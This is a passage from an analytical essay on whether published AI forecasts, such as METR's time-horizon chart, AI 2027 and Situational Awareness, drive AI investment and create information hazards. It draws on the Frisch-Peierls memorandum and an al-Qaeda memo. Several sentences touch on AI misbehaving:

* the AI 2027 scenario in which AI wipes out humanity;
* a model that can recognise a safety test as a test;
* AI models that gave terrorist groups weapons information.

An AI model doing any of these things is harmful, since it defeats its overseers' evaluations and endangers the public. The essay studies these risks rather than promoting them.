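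According to a formula of Peierls's, the sphere needed a radius of about 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimeters. Such a sphere is smaller than a golf ball and weighs about 570 grams. The reaction would also be fast enough that much of the energy could come out before the sphere blew itself apart. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ nuclei, so if the number splitting doubled in each round, about 81 rounds would split them all. At 2.6 billionths of a second per round, this would take a fifth of a microsecond. Frisch and Peierls concluded that a few kilograms could explode with the force of thousands of tons of dynamite.

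Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass by a factor of nearly 90. The modern value of the cross-section is about an eighth of the one Frisch used, and uranium is denser than he thought. With both values corrected, Peierls's formula gives about 180 kilograms. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, so other simplifications in the formula must have partly offset the error in the cross-section.

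The conclusion held despite the mistake because a bomber could carry 50 kilograms almost as easily as half a kilogram, though it could not carry 12 tonnes. The mistake may even have made the memorandum more persuasive, since separating half a kilogram of uranium-235 looked like a much smaller industrial job than separating a hundred times as much.

Mark Oliphant, who headed their department, passed the memorandum to Tizard, who sent it to Thomson. Thomson, whose committee was about to disband, changed his mind. The government set up a new group, the MAUD Committee, which divided the research among four universities and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Britain then began a full weapons program, code-named Tube Alloys. Oliphant flew to the United States that August and pressed American scientists to take the findings seriously. Without the committee's work, the American project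 would probably have started months later.

Nobody in the government treated the memorandum as a demonstration. At Tizard's odds, it would have needed a likelihood ratio of 100,000 to make success as likely as failure, and no calculation by two refugees could have been such strong evidence. But a committee and some experiments cost little compared with the danger of a German bomb, so the memorandum only had to show that the idea was worth checking. The committee's measurements then had to justify the much larger sums that followed.

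Frisch and Peierls had almost no official standing. As enemy aliens, they could not join Oliphant's secret work on radar, and the committee at first kept them out of its discussions. Their idea got a hearing because Oliphant vouched for it and other physicists could repeat the calculation. So Byrnes's unknown person with the right idea can succeed if a respected messenger presents it and experts can check the argument.

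The memorandum would have failed Millidge's test, since nobody yet had enough pure uranium-235 to show that the idea worked. Peierls later said that any competent nuclear physicist would have reached similar answers, and that he and Frisch were unusual only in asking the questions. The hazard was almost entirely an attention hazard, because the facts were public and the two men pointed out what followed from them. Byrnes worried more about forecasts that name an obscure route than about those that only give a date, and the memorandum named such a route, pure uranium-235.

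However, Frisch and Peierls did not publish. Peierls typed the memorandum himself and made a single carbon copy. So the case shows that a forecast can persuade the government that receives it to act, but it doesn't show what would have happened if every government had read it. Their secrecy also shows that they considered their calculation dangerous, even though anyone could already read about fission in *Nature*.

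### Is there a theory behind the AI trend lines?

Frisch and Peierls could explain why a large enough sphere would explode, but AI researchers have only a partial explanation of why models fail at long tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing each one. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task with 69 steps. If developers halve the error rate to 0.5%, the agent has the same chance with 138 steps, so its time horizon doubles.

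This simple model explains how small improvements in reliability can lead to much longer horizons. It doesn't explain why developers could halve the error rate every seven months, or how long they could keep doing so. Scaling laws, which relate a language model's errors in predicting text to the computing power used to train it, come closest to a theory of that. But they are also patterns in past results, and nobody can use them to work out whether a language model will complete a month-long project.

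Such charts also have a problem with their vertical axis. Lewis points out in *General capability* (2026) that a degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on a thermometer, but AI capability has no such unit. A small gain on a benchmark might reflect a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. Lewis argues that scores can at best reliably show which of two models is better, which is not enough to tell whether progress is speeding up. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) overlooked this difficulty and reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, when METR had measured only a doubling in the length of tasks.

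Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship was close to a straight line, as METR's chart assumes, but nobody has enough data to tell whether it stays straight for tasks that take months.

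The trend may accelerate. Cotra points out that people usually divide a month-long project into smaller pieces, but can hardly divide an hour spent fixing one bug. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others, and together they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because somebody still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it. If it did work, the step from week-long to year-long tasks would be much smaller than it looks on the chart.

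The main difference between the memorandum and the trend lines is how wrong their numbers can be before their conclusions change. Frisch and Peierls were off by a factor of nearly 90 but were still right that an aircraft could carry the bomb. In the AI Futures Project's model, one poorly measured number about how fast horizons will grow can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer by more than 20 years.

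### When a forecast comes close to a demonstration

An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse is almost as convincing as the eclipse itself. People trust it enough to book hotels years in advance because the mechanism is well understood, other astronomers can check the positions of the Sun and Moon, and earlier forecasts have been accurate to the minute.

Without a known mechanism, the length of the extrapolation matters a great deal. Suppose the best time horizon is now 40 hours and doubles either every seven months, as in the long-run trend, or every four months, as Newsroom America has it. In six months the horizon would be between 72 and 113 hours, and those two estimates are close enough for most plans. In three years it would be between about 1,400 and 20,000 hours, or between eight months and ten years of human work.

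AI companies may forecast their own models more accurately because they know how their training methods have behaved in smaller runs. Outsiders usually don't have the data or know the method, so they have to take the company's word.

Trust in the source is the easiest of these conditions to meet without the others. A famous scientist can convince a government that a capability will arrive by a certain date even when no data support it, and the government may then spend as much as if it had seen a working system. This is a reason to worry more about confident statements from the heads of AI companies than about an anonymous analyst's careful chart.

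When an outside forecaster extends a trend, the forecast becomes less credible the further ahead it looks. A forecast for next spring may be nearly as convincing as a demonstration, but the product will probably be on sale by then, so a rival who believes the forecast gains a few months at most. A forecast for 2030 could give the rival years of notice, but much less reason to act on it. The exception would be a forecast like Frisch and Peierls's, which identifies an overlooked approach and lets experts check step by step that it would work.

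## Have published forecasts and trend charts increased investment in AI?

Some investors have repeated AI forecasts to founders. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, told start-up founders that the performance of AI agents on long tasks was the "one exponential curve to bet on". Sequoia's *2026* extends METR's seven-month doubling time to predict that agents will reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

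Grady and Huang thought that agents could already work reliably for about 30 minutes. From there, reaching eight hours takes four doublings, until spring 2028. A working year of 2,000 hours takes twelve, until early 2033, and a century of such years takes between 18 and 19, until late 2036. The last date assumes that the trend holds while horizons grow 400,000-fold.

The two investors were impressed by Claude Code and other programming agents, which they wrote had crossed a threshold in the previous few weeks. They used the chart to argue that the improvement would continue, but do not say that it persuaded Sequoia to fund anything. They also thanked Noam Brown of OpenAI and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic for reading drafts, so they had better sources on AI progress than a public chart. Most founders lack such sources, and one who read Grady and Huang's claim that the "ambitious version of your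 roadmap just became the realistic one" might have gone ahead with a large project after hesitating over it.

Ashu Garg, another venture investor, used the chart in a similar way. His *Software, meet your new user* cites METR for a rise from 2 hours to 12 within a year. It also cites signs of demand, such as Claude Code's 4% share of public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

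In April 2026 Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote, in an article that The Star reprinted, that AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers were obsessed with the chart. He thought it might be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart was holding up the global stock market. He also wrote that chief executives had radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. But he named no investor who had bought shares because of the chart and no executive who had changed plans.

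Roose acknowledged that others had made the remark about the stock market before him. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon had joked that the chart was a "load bearing institution" for the world's markets. Roose's article and the joke therefore shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence. The press has certainly spread the chart, though. The journalist Thompson assumed his readers might have seen it several thousand times.

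### Does the chart work as Moore's law did?

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (June 2026), by someone who had written one of METR's test tasks, argues that METR's chart is probably doing more harm than good. It also appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. It argues that the chart is more useful to AI companies, investors and suppliers than to the public, who use AI every day and already have a fair idea of what it can do. Because venture capitalists follow one another, it reasons, praise from Sequoia has probably brought more money into AI. On this view, the chart helps cause the progress it predicts, because the money pays for better models that keep the curve rising.

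The essay compares this to Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue. Carver Mead, who named the law, said in a 1992 talk that it looked like a physical law only in retrospect, and that to people in the industry it was about human activity and "what you're allowed to believe". Moore himself called it "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 2000. Companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve, so they all invested enough to keep up.

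Such a belief is especially useful in the chip industry because no company makes a chip alone. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and design software, which suppliers have to start working on years in advance. A lens maker that finishes on time gains nothing if the chemicals are two years late. When everyone believes in the same date, each supplier can invest with some confidence that the others are doing the same, even before anyone knows exactly how to meet it.

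AI companies also depend on suppliers that plan years ahead, such as chip makers and power companies. But while a chip supplier can design a machine for a given transistor size, nobody can design a power station, or even a training run, for a time horizon of 100 hours. METR may have more in common with Mary Meeker, the stock analyst whom Roose also mentions. Her slides about the growth of online business moved markets during the internet boom, which suggests that a chart can affect share prices without giving engineers a target.

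METR published its chart on 19 March 2025, after the release of all the models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart can't have caused the six years of growth that it first recorded. This is an important difference from Moore's law, which the chip industry knew about for most of the period the law describes. METR's chart could still have affected later growth. A data center takes a year or more to build, and companies train models in it later still, so if the chart attracted money in 2025, much of the effect on capabilities would not have appeared before 2026 or 2027.

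The same reader argued that AI progress follows scaling laws, which do not depend on anyone's will. That is only half right, because people decide how much computing power to buy. As a rough illustration, let the time horizon $H$ depend on training compute $C$ as

$$H \propto C^{k}$$

The AI Futures Project puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, or two doublings. Horizons that double every seven months go through about 1.7 doublings a year, so $k$ is about 0.86. If companies doubled their compute only once a year, horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven. (This credits compute with all the progress, although better algorithms account for some of it.)

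The same growth rate gives a sense of how much harm extra investment could do. When compute grows fourfold a year, a lasting increase of 5% brings every later training run forward by

$$\frac{\log 1.05}{\log 4} \approx 0.035 \text{ years}$$

which is 13 days. An increase of 50% would bring it forward by three and a half months. A chart that persuaded investors to spend another 5% would have moved an enormous amount of money, but it would have cost the world less than two weeks of preparation. It could do more harm if it steered the money to a neglected method.

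### A METR researcher's test

Some people worried about the chart's influence on developers well before the June essay. In *Cole Wyeth's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread he began in 2024, Wyeth called time horizon about the last benchmark he wanted AI companies to optimize. He reasoned that training models to score well would make them better at acting independently for long periods and at the kind of work that leads to recursive self-improvement. He asked what METR had said about this.

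Thomas Kwa, the first-named author of METR's original study, replied in a personal capacity that some hype was unavoidable but the project was still highly positive overall. He said that if the chart's primary effect were to increase investment in recursive self-improvement, companies would ask METR how to make their models more agentic (better at pursuing a goal through many steps). Business customers would choose between models by time horizon, and leaked or published company plans would include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. He added that Moore's law probably sped up progress because it let chip companies plan for the next generation, and that such planning is much harder with time horizons.

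Kwa is well placed to know whether companies ask METR for such advice, though outsiders have to rely on his account. The sales prediction also seems to hold. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, written after METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, predicted that a new record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand work over to AI. That is a commentator's opinion, and sales records would be better evidence.

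The evidence on company plans is less clear. OpenAI and Google now publish time horizons for their own internal work, which Naam compared with METR's. These figures measure existing models, and neither company has to treat them as targets. But companies often try to improve what they regularly measure, so Kwa's prediction may need revisiting in a year or two.

A more serious problem is that the test covers developers and customers, while the June essay is mainly about investors. A fund manager could see the chart and put another billion dollars into AI without asking METR for advice, and the company that receives the money could spend it on chips without having a horizon target. Kwa's test is good evidence that the chart hasn't changed what the leading companies are trying to build, but much weaker evidence about the chart's effect on how much money they can raise.

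Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in the discussion that people exaggerate how much AI companies care about benchmarks. He said the companies have hundreds of millions of users, and a normal user choosing between two models doesn't know or care about their scores. He added that OpenAI had reasons to care about long tasks and AI research, but "the METR benchmark has nothing to do with it".

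Barak knows more about OpenAI's decisions than any outside observer, but he has an interest in defending the company and can't speak for other companies. Roose reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores. Both accounts could be true if companies choose their research for other reasons and then boast about good scores. *How to game the METR plot* supports Barak's account. It finds that many of METR's 1.5- to 3.5-hour tasks involve cybersecurity or machine learning, and that OpenAI openly aims to improve its programming models in those areas, but it concludes that companies probably have incentives other than higher scores to do so.

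Kwa's underlying argument was that companies already believed in recursive self-improvement and the public didn't. Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, fits this description. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. But the filing dates from October 2026, so it can't show what Anthropic intended before the chart existed.

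This argument, like Sevilla's earlier defense of Epoch, covers only the leading companies. The public that Kwa wanted to inform also includes potential investors, such as pension funds, smaller technology firms and governments. A chart that convinces voters that rapid progress is possible will convince some of these investors too.

### The essay that became a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, based an investment strategy on his own forecast. His 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that artificial general intelligence was plausible by 2027. It also predicted that the US government would take charge of a national project to build the technology, and urged the country to stay ahead of China.

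*How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that the essay became required reading in Silicon Valley. In July 2024, a month after publishing it, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund with the same name, although he had never managed money. The fund's assets peaked at $45 billion in July 2026. Online followers studied its quarterly filings for clues about which AI shares to buy, so the forecast may have influenced the investment of more money than the fund controlled.

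No other published AI forecast is so visibly connected to a large sum of money, but the $45 billion is a poor measure of what the essay added to AI investment. The fund had gained more than 1,000% since it began, so about $4 billion invested at the start would have grown to $45 billion. The fund also bought shares on the stock market, where the money goes to the previous owner. A higher share price helps an AI company only indirectly, by making it cheaper to raise new money.

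The fund had reportedly borrowed to reach leverage of up to 400%. If that means it held four dollars of shares for every dollar its investors put in, a 20% fall in share prices would wipe out 80% of their money. When chip shares dropped in July 2026, Aschenbrenner had to sell his leveraged shares at a discount to Citadel, a larger investment firm. About $10 billion remained. Investment prompted by a forecast can thus be reversed within days, and a forced sale this large can push down the same shares that the fund had helped push up.

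Aschenbrenner kept the same strategy after the losses. Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (2026) reported a new $400 million bet in August. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026) reported that the fund had rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI shares and options before prices fell again in October. By November he was considering trading with borrowed money again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026).

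The essay's influence on American policy is harder to trace. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. This was close to what Aschenbrenner had predicted five months earlier. But people have compared ambitious technology programs to the Manhattan Project for decades, and the commission's job is to examine security risks from China. The commissioners also didn't say where they got the idea, which weakens the resemblance as evidence of the essay's influence.

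### *AI 2027* and its readers

*AI 2027* found a much wider audience after its release in April 2025. Within a few weeks, the AI Futures Project had counted almost a million visitors to its website, and team members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In an interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours mentions video versions with millions of views.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and his co-authors denied wanting a self-fulfilling prophecy and wrote that they "hope that what we depict does not come to pass". There is little reason to doubt them, since AI wipes out humanity in one of the scenario's two endings, and Kokotajlo had given up millions of dollars in OpenAI shares so he could criticize the company. But their intentions don't determine what readers do. In the scenario, the leading company gets far ahead by automating AI research, while China steals one of its models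 and stays about two months behind. A reader could take this as a warning, or as advice to automate research before somebody else does.

OpenAI's staff probably learned little they could use from *AI 2027*, because its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had been their colleague until 2024 and the company already wanted to automate research. Politicians were more likely to find that idea new. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* notes that US Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat he had read the forecast.

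Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what his answer showed. One thought the *AI 2027* scenario had failed, since the vice president had come away worrying about a race with China. Another replied that American officials had worried about China for over a decade, and that it was a success if Vance would consider a pause at all. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how Vance would have answered if he had never read *AI 2027*.

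### Why the cause is hard to isolate

People can easily mistake a citation for an influence, as the history of *AI 2027* shows. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* calls METR's measure the main input to the scenario's timeline forecast. But Kokotajlo wrote in a forum comment that he and his co-authors had formed their views, and mostly finished the scenario, before METR published the chart. The AI Futures Project also says that it added the version of its forecast that extrapolates time horizons late in the process, and did so because that version was easier to understand. Investors may also cite the chart to explain decisions they had already made.

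Sequoia's essay gives some reason to suspect this. In a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025, programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. METR later estimated a speed-up of about 20%. An investor who relied on METR's findings whether or not they favored AI would still have had to explain the trial's result, but Grady and Huang don't mention it.

AI had also begun to earn money, which gave investors another reason to fund it. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to press reports collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Revenue growth like this could have attracted investors even if METR had never published a chart.

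Revenue can't explain all of the investment, though. Anthropic earned roughly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is nearly twelve years of revenue at the same pace. The company and the people who finance it must be relying on some forecast of growth. The AI Futures Project points out that investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $30 billion in 2025, though the company had never made a product. Predictions clearly matter to investment in AI, but the most influential ones may be those that companies show to investors in private.

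On 5 November 2026, METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% the same day. If good news about AI progress were holding up the market, the finding should have raised prices. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing and returns on AI spending, and to the possibility that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centers.

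This doesn't prove that METR's finding had no effect, since shares might have fallen further without it. Many traders may not have seen it in time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried the Associated Press account at 3:15 p.m. in New York, 45 minutes before the stock exchange closed. Measuring the effect would require knowing exactly when METR released the finding and how prices moved in the minutes afterward.

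Total spending is no easier to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies would have spent between $550 billion and $700 billion in a given year without a particular trend chart. If the chart raised spending by 2%, it would have added at least $11 billion. Nobody could detect that increase in the total, because the range for what companies would have spent anyway is $150 billion wide.

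### What better evidence would look like

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* relies on published articles and acknowledges it can't take private information into account. Kwa and Barak relied on what they knew from their own jobs. None of them cited an investment memo, interviews with investors or a statistical study of share prices.

Memos written before an investment would be especially informative, because venture firms use them to record what they expect a company to achieve and why. If a firm had rejected a maker of AI agents in February 2025 and funded it in April, and its second memo gave METR's chart as the main reason, that would be strong evidence that the chart had an effect. A memo that included the chart among twenty others would prove little. Interviews could reach more investors, but people often misremember their reasons, and citing a respected chart is more flattering than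 admitting to a fear of missing out. Interviewers might learn more by asking investors which projects they had nearly rejected and what changed their minds.

An event study compares a share's price movement on the day of some news with the movement that its usual relationship to the market would predict. If $R$ is the share's return on that day and $R_m$ is the market's, the unexplained part is

$$R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

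where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the share's earlier behavior. One day is rarely enough. If the unexplained part normally varies by about 2 percentage points from day to day, and a new result from METR raises AI shares by half a point on average, a researcher would need about 64 such results before the effect was twice as large as its standard error. Gilbert and colleagues had well over a hundred releases of the Leading Economic Index to work with when they found that traders mistook old information for news.

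METR also tends to publish a model's time horizon soon after the model's release, when investors are reacting to the product itself. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update on 20 November 2026, one day after Anthropic's shares began trading.

Revisions to METR's estimates would make a cleaner test. When METR changes its tasks or statistical method, its estimate for an old model can rise or fall even though the model is unchanged. If investors put more money into AI agents after an upward revision and less after a downward one, a change in the product could not be the reason. Share prices would show only whether traders had reacted, so researchers would also need to track funding rounds and chip orders over the next few months.

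## When do the benefits of publishing a forecast outweigh the added hazard?

Forecasters have to decide whether to publish a forecast before anyone can measure how it will affect investment. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of experts to rate research questions about AI forecasting. The experts rated the information hazards of forecasts 4.17 out of 5 for importance on average, compared with 3.83 across all the questions, and thought the subject easier to study than most. Six years later, forecasters still rely mainly on their own judgment when deciding whether to publish.

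The benefit and the added hazard of publishing a forecast both depend on who reads it. It adds hazard only if it reaches someone who could act on it dangerously and had not already learned as much from products, and it does good only if a reader can use the warning.

### Who learns something new?

The leading AI companies learn the least from a published forecast. They can buy one another's products and have unreleased models of their own, so a trend line based on public scores is usually behind what they know. A forecast could still influence them if it described a promising method they had overlooked, but outsiders seldom know of one.

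A late entrant, such as a technology firm that has never trained a leading model, can also buy the products and learn what it would have to match today, but a new project might take 18 months. If the best time horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every seven months, it will be about 240 hours by the time the firm finishes. A forecast can therefore lead the firm to aim higher, or to give up because it expects never to catch up.

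Investors can see from products and company accounts that AI agents work and that customers pay for them, but not how long the growth will last, which heavily affects the value of a data center. Some investors can ask people inside the AI companies, as Sequoia's partners did, but a pension fund may have little besides public charts to rely on. There is little evidence that such charts have influenced much investment, but investors have more use for a forecast than the leading companies do.

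Government officials can try the same products as everyone else, but they need to know about new capabilities well before a product launches. A law might take two years to pass and put into effect. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every seven months, the law will first apply to AI that can do tasks about eleven times as long as when officials began drafting it. Governments therefore have the most to gain from a good forecast. The same forecast could also be hazardous, because governments could respond to it by starting a national AI program.

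Many people use AI for short questions and never watch an agent work on a large software project. A forecast can help them decide how to vote or what to study, and hardly any of them could build a competing model. But a forecast meant for voters also reaches investors, as METR's chart did.

People who want to misuse AI mostly need a product that works now. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the security analyst Peter Bergen writes that terrorists favor accessible and reliable tools, and points out that mass shootings have killed many more Americans since 2001 than biological weapons have. He also cites interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram, which had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of Islamic State who already used the products had trained the group in person, so it didn't need a forecast to discover AI.

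Such groups have probably learned a good deal about more serious weapons from products too. Bergen reports that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction, and 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available. A general prediction that AI will make such weapons easier to build therefore adds little for anyone who tries the products. A prediction that singles out one neglected weapon could add more by creating an attention hazard.

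### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known evidence that a warning can create an attention hazard comes from a computer that al-Qaeda left behind in Afghanistan. Alan Cullison of the Wall Street Journal bought two computers in Kabul in late 2001. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the newspaper paid a looter $1,100 for a desktop, and American officials confirmed its files were authentic.

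The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, quotes a message from 15 April 1999. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, told Muhammad Atef, the head of the group's military committee, that despite the danger of biological weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading about these weapons, explained that the enemy had done so by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply from easily obtained materials.

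Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had little reason to invent this, but he didn't name the warnings he had in mind. Pita and Gunaratna suggest they may have included a television appearance in November 1997 by the American defense secretary, William Cohen. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, wrote instead that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If Tenet was right, a demonstration drew al-Qaeda's attention before any warning did. The two explanations are compatible, since Tenet was referring to weapons of mass destruction in general.

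Al-Qaeda started its program in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The first scientist it recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when the American-led invasion began in October 2001. The warnings may have given al-Qaeda the idea, but not the materials or the skill, and it never produced a weapon.

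The memo is good evidence that experts can attract an attacker's interest by discussing a danger in public. Officials may also have needed the warnings to prepare a defense, so the memo doesn't show that the experts should have kept quiet, but it does suggest that they should be careful about what they stress. Cohen could have argued for better defenses without suggesting that a bag of powder was all an attacker needed. AI forecasters face a similar choice when they describe how a future model might help someone build a weapon. A forecast of how well AI will write software is far less useful to an attacker.

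### Christiano's estimate

The most detailed defense of publishing information about AI capabilities is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which argues that such information greatly reduces risk even if it also attracts investment. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center at the time and wrote the piece at the request of its evaluation team, ARC Evals (later METR), but he stressed that he spoke only for himself.

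Christiano expected people who work with language models to learn little from published tests, because they already have a good sense of what the models can do, but he expected outsiders to learn much more. He also thought the people most eager to build AI were already short of chips and trained researchers, so extra enthusiasm would speed them up only slightly. He thought governments respond more to clear evidence and expert agreement. Companies benefit too, because a developer that underestimates its own model may protect it poorly or trust a safety test that the model can recognize as a test.

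His argument was mainly about the abilities and limits of existing systems. But he also wanted people to understand how those abilities were likely to change, so part of his argument applies to forecasts.

Christiano then argued that slower progress later would partly offset faster progress now. Companies can quickly adopt an easy improvement they have neglected once they start investing, so adopting it early leaves them fewer easy improvements for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day, through better agents built on language models, would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers would have better systems to study.

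These guesses can be combined. If $r$ is the number of days that come back later and $v$ is the value of a later day compared with a day now, speeding up AI by one day has a net cost of

$$1 - rv$$

| Days returned later ($r$) | Net cost if a later day is worth the same ($v = 1$) | Net cost if a later day is worth twice as much ($v = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
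| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

With Christiano's central guesses, the net harm is zero. With his most favorable value for $r$, speeding up AI would help. In the last row, faster progress now also speeds up later progress, so the world loses time from both.

The lower rows are probably more realistic today. Christiano assumed in his example that companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents, but the revenue from Claude Code shows that agents are no longer a neglected area. He noted that $r$ is lower in areas with heavy investment, and put it well below zero for improvements in computing hardware. A forecast that persuades investors to pay for more and better chips could therefore have an $r$ below zero.

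Christiano made what he called a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are five to ten times the harm from acceleration. Suppose this ratio assumed that half of each day lost to acceleration is later regained. If none is regained, the harm doubles and the ratio falls to between 2.5 and 5. If governments and the public also make only half as much use of the information as he hoped, it falls to between 1.25 and 2.5. If investors also respond twice as strongly as he expected, it falls to between about 0.6 and 1.25, and publishing could do more harm than good.

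Reversing his conclusion takes three unfavorable changes, which is somewhat reassuring. But all three could apply at once, and nobody has measured any of them.

### Do investors gain more than the public?

Christiano expected outsiders to learn the most, but outsiders include investors. An investor can buy shares the same day they read a chart, while a legislature may need years to pass a law. The June 2026 essay criticizing METR's chart also argued that the chart helps investors more than the public.

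The objection is weaker for professional investors, who can pay for expert advice or talk to AI researchers. A member of parliament has fewer such contacts and can more easily dismiss a company's statements as advertising. A public forecast from a trusted source narrows the gap between what these two readers know. The objection is stronger for pension funds and smaller technology companies, which know little more than the public does but have much more money.

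Some people also doubt that governments could do anything useful with a warning. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, encountered this doubt when she planned to fund research to measure and forecast the abilities of language models. She expected the research to bring powerful AI closer but thought the benefits would outweigh this. She asked 47 senior people who worked on catastrophic risks from AI whether she should go ahead, and 30 replied (Cotra, 2023, *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*). Twenty-five were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative.

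Nate Soares doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities, and he feared that tests could give people a false sense of security. Oliver Habryka leaned positive on the grants, but said it depended on how much training of advanced agents they paid for. He thought a $5 million training run would be bad, but experiments costing less than about $1 million were probably good.

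The survey was a sensible check on Cotra's judgment, but it can't settle the matter. She chose the people herself, and 17 did not reply. Of the 30 who did, 11 said their first instinct was to feel torn. The respondents were experts on AI risk, with no special knowledge of how investors would react.

Cotra ran the survey because of a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each publish something harmful, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to publish it, and the caution of the others makes no difference. Suppose that ten groups independently consider the same harmful forecast, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is

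$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

A group can reduce this risk by finding out what the others think before it publishes. The problem matters less for simple extrapolations from public data, because if one analyst holds a forecast back, another will probably publish something similar within weeks.

A commenter on Christiano's post made a similar point about tests. Trying a dangerous use of AI under controlled conditions seems clearly good if somebody was about to try it anyway, but it is much harder to justify if nobody else would have tried it, or only much later.

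### What forecasters and evaluators do in practice

In a 2022 forum discussion after its launch, Epoch described how it decided whether to publish its work. When someone announced plans to publish a paper or post, any staff member could object. The staff then discussed the objection and did not publish if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefits. If they couldn't agree, they asked trusted partners for advice. They shared some unpublished work privately, case by case.

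Jaime Sevilla remembered three in-depth discussions of this kind, none of which had led to a substantive change. When Epoch did drop projects or edit articles, it was because staff had noticed the problem themselves. A formal right to object may therefore matter less than whether researchers think about hazards when they choose a project. Outsiders can't easily check such a record. One forum member objected to asking about it, because an organization with a secret project might have to lie.

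METR has become much more open since 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. That August, the team described tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts, the details of the agents and most discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. It gave only the number of agents that had completed each task, which made the models hard to compare. A commenter on Christiano's post had worried that companies would compete for the best result. The team discussed the risks of publication in an appendix to its report and expanded on them in *Managing risks of our own work*.

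By March 2025, METR was publishing a separate time horizon for each named model. Christiano had wanted it to share more, especially details of how the agents worked. When Thomas Kwa defended the chart, he listed several of METR's precautions. METR publishes no leaderboard and does not color the models by company. It also keeps many tasks private, though mainly to prevent developers from training their models on them. Kwa had also considered publishing less often or seeking less publicity, but neither option appealed to him at the time.

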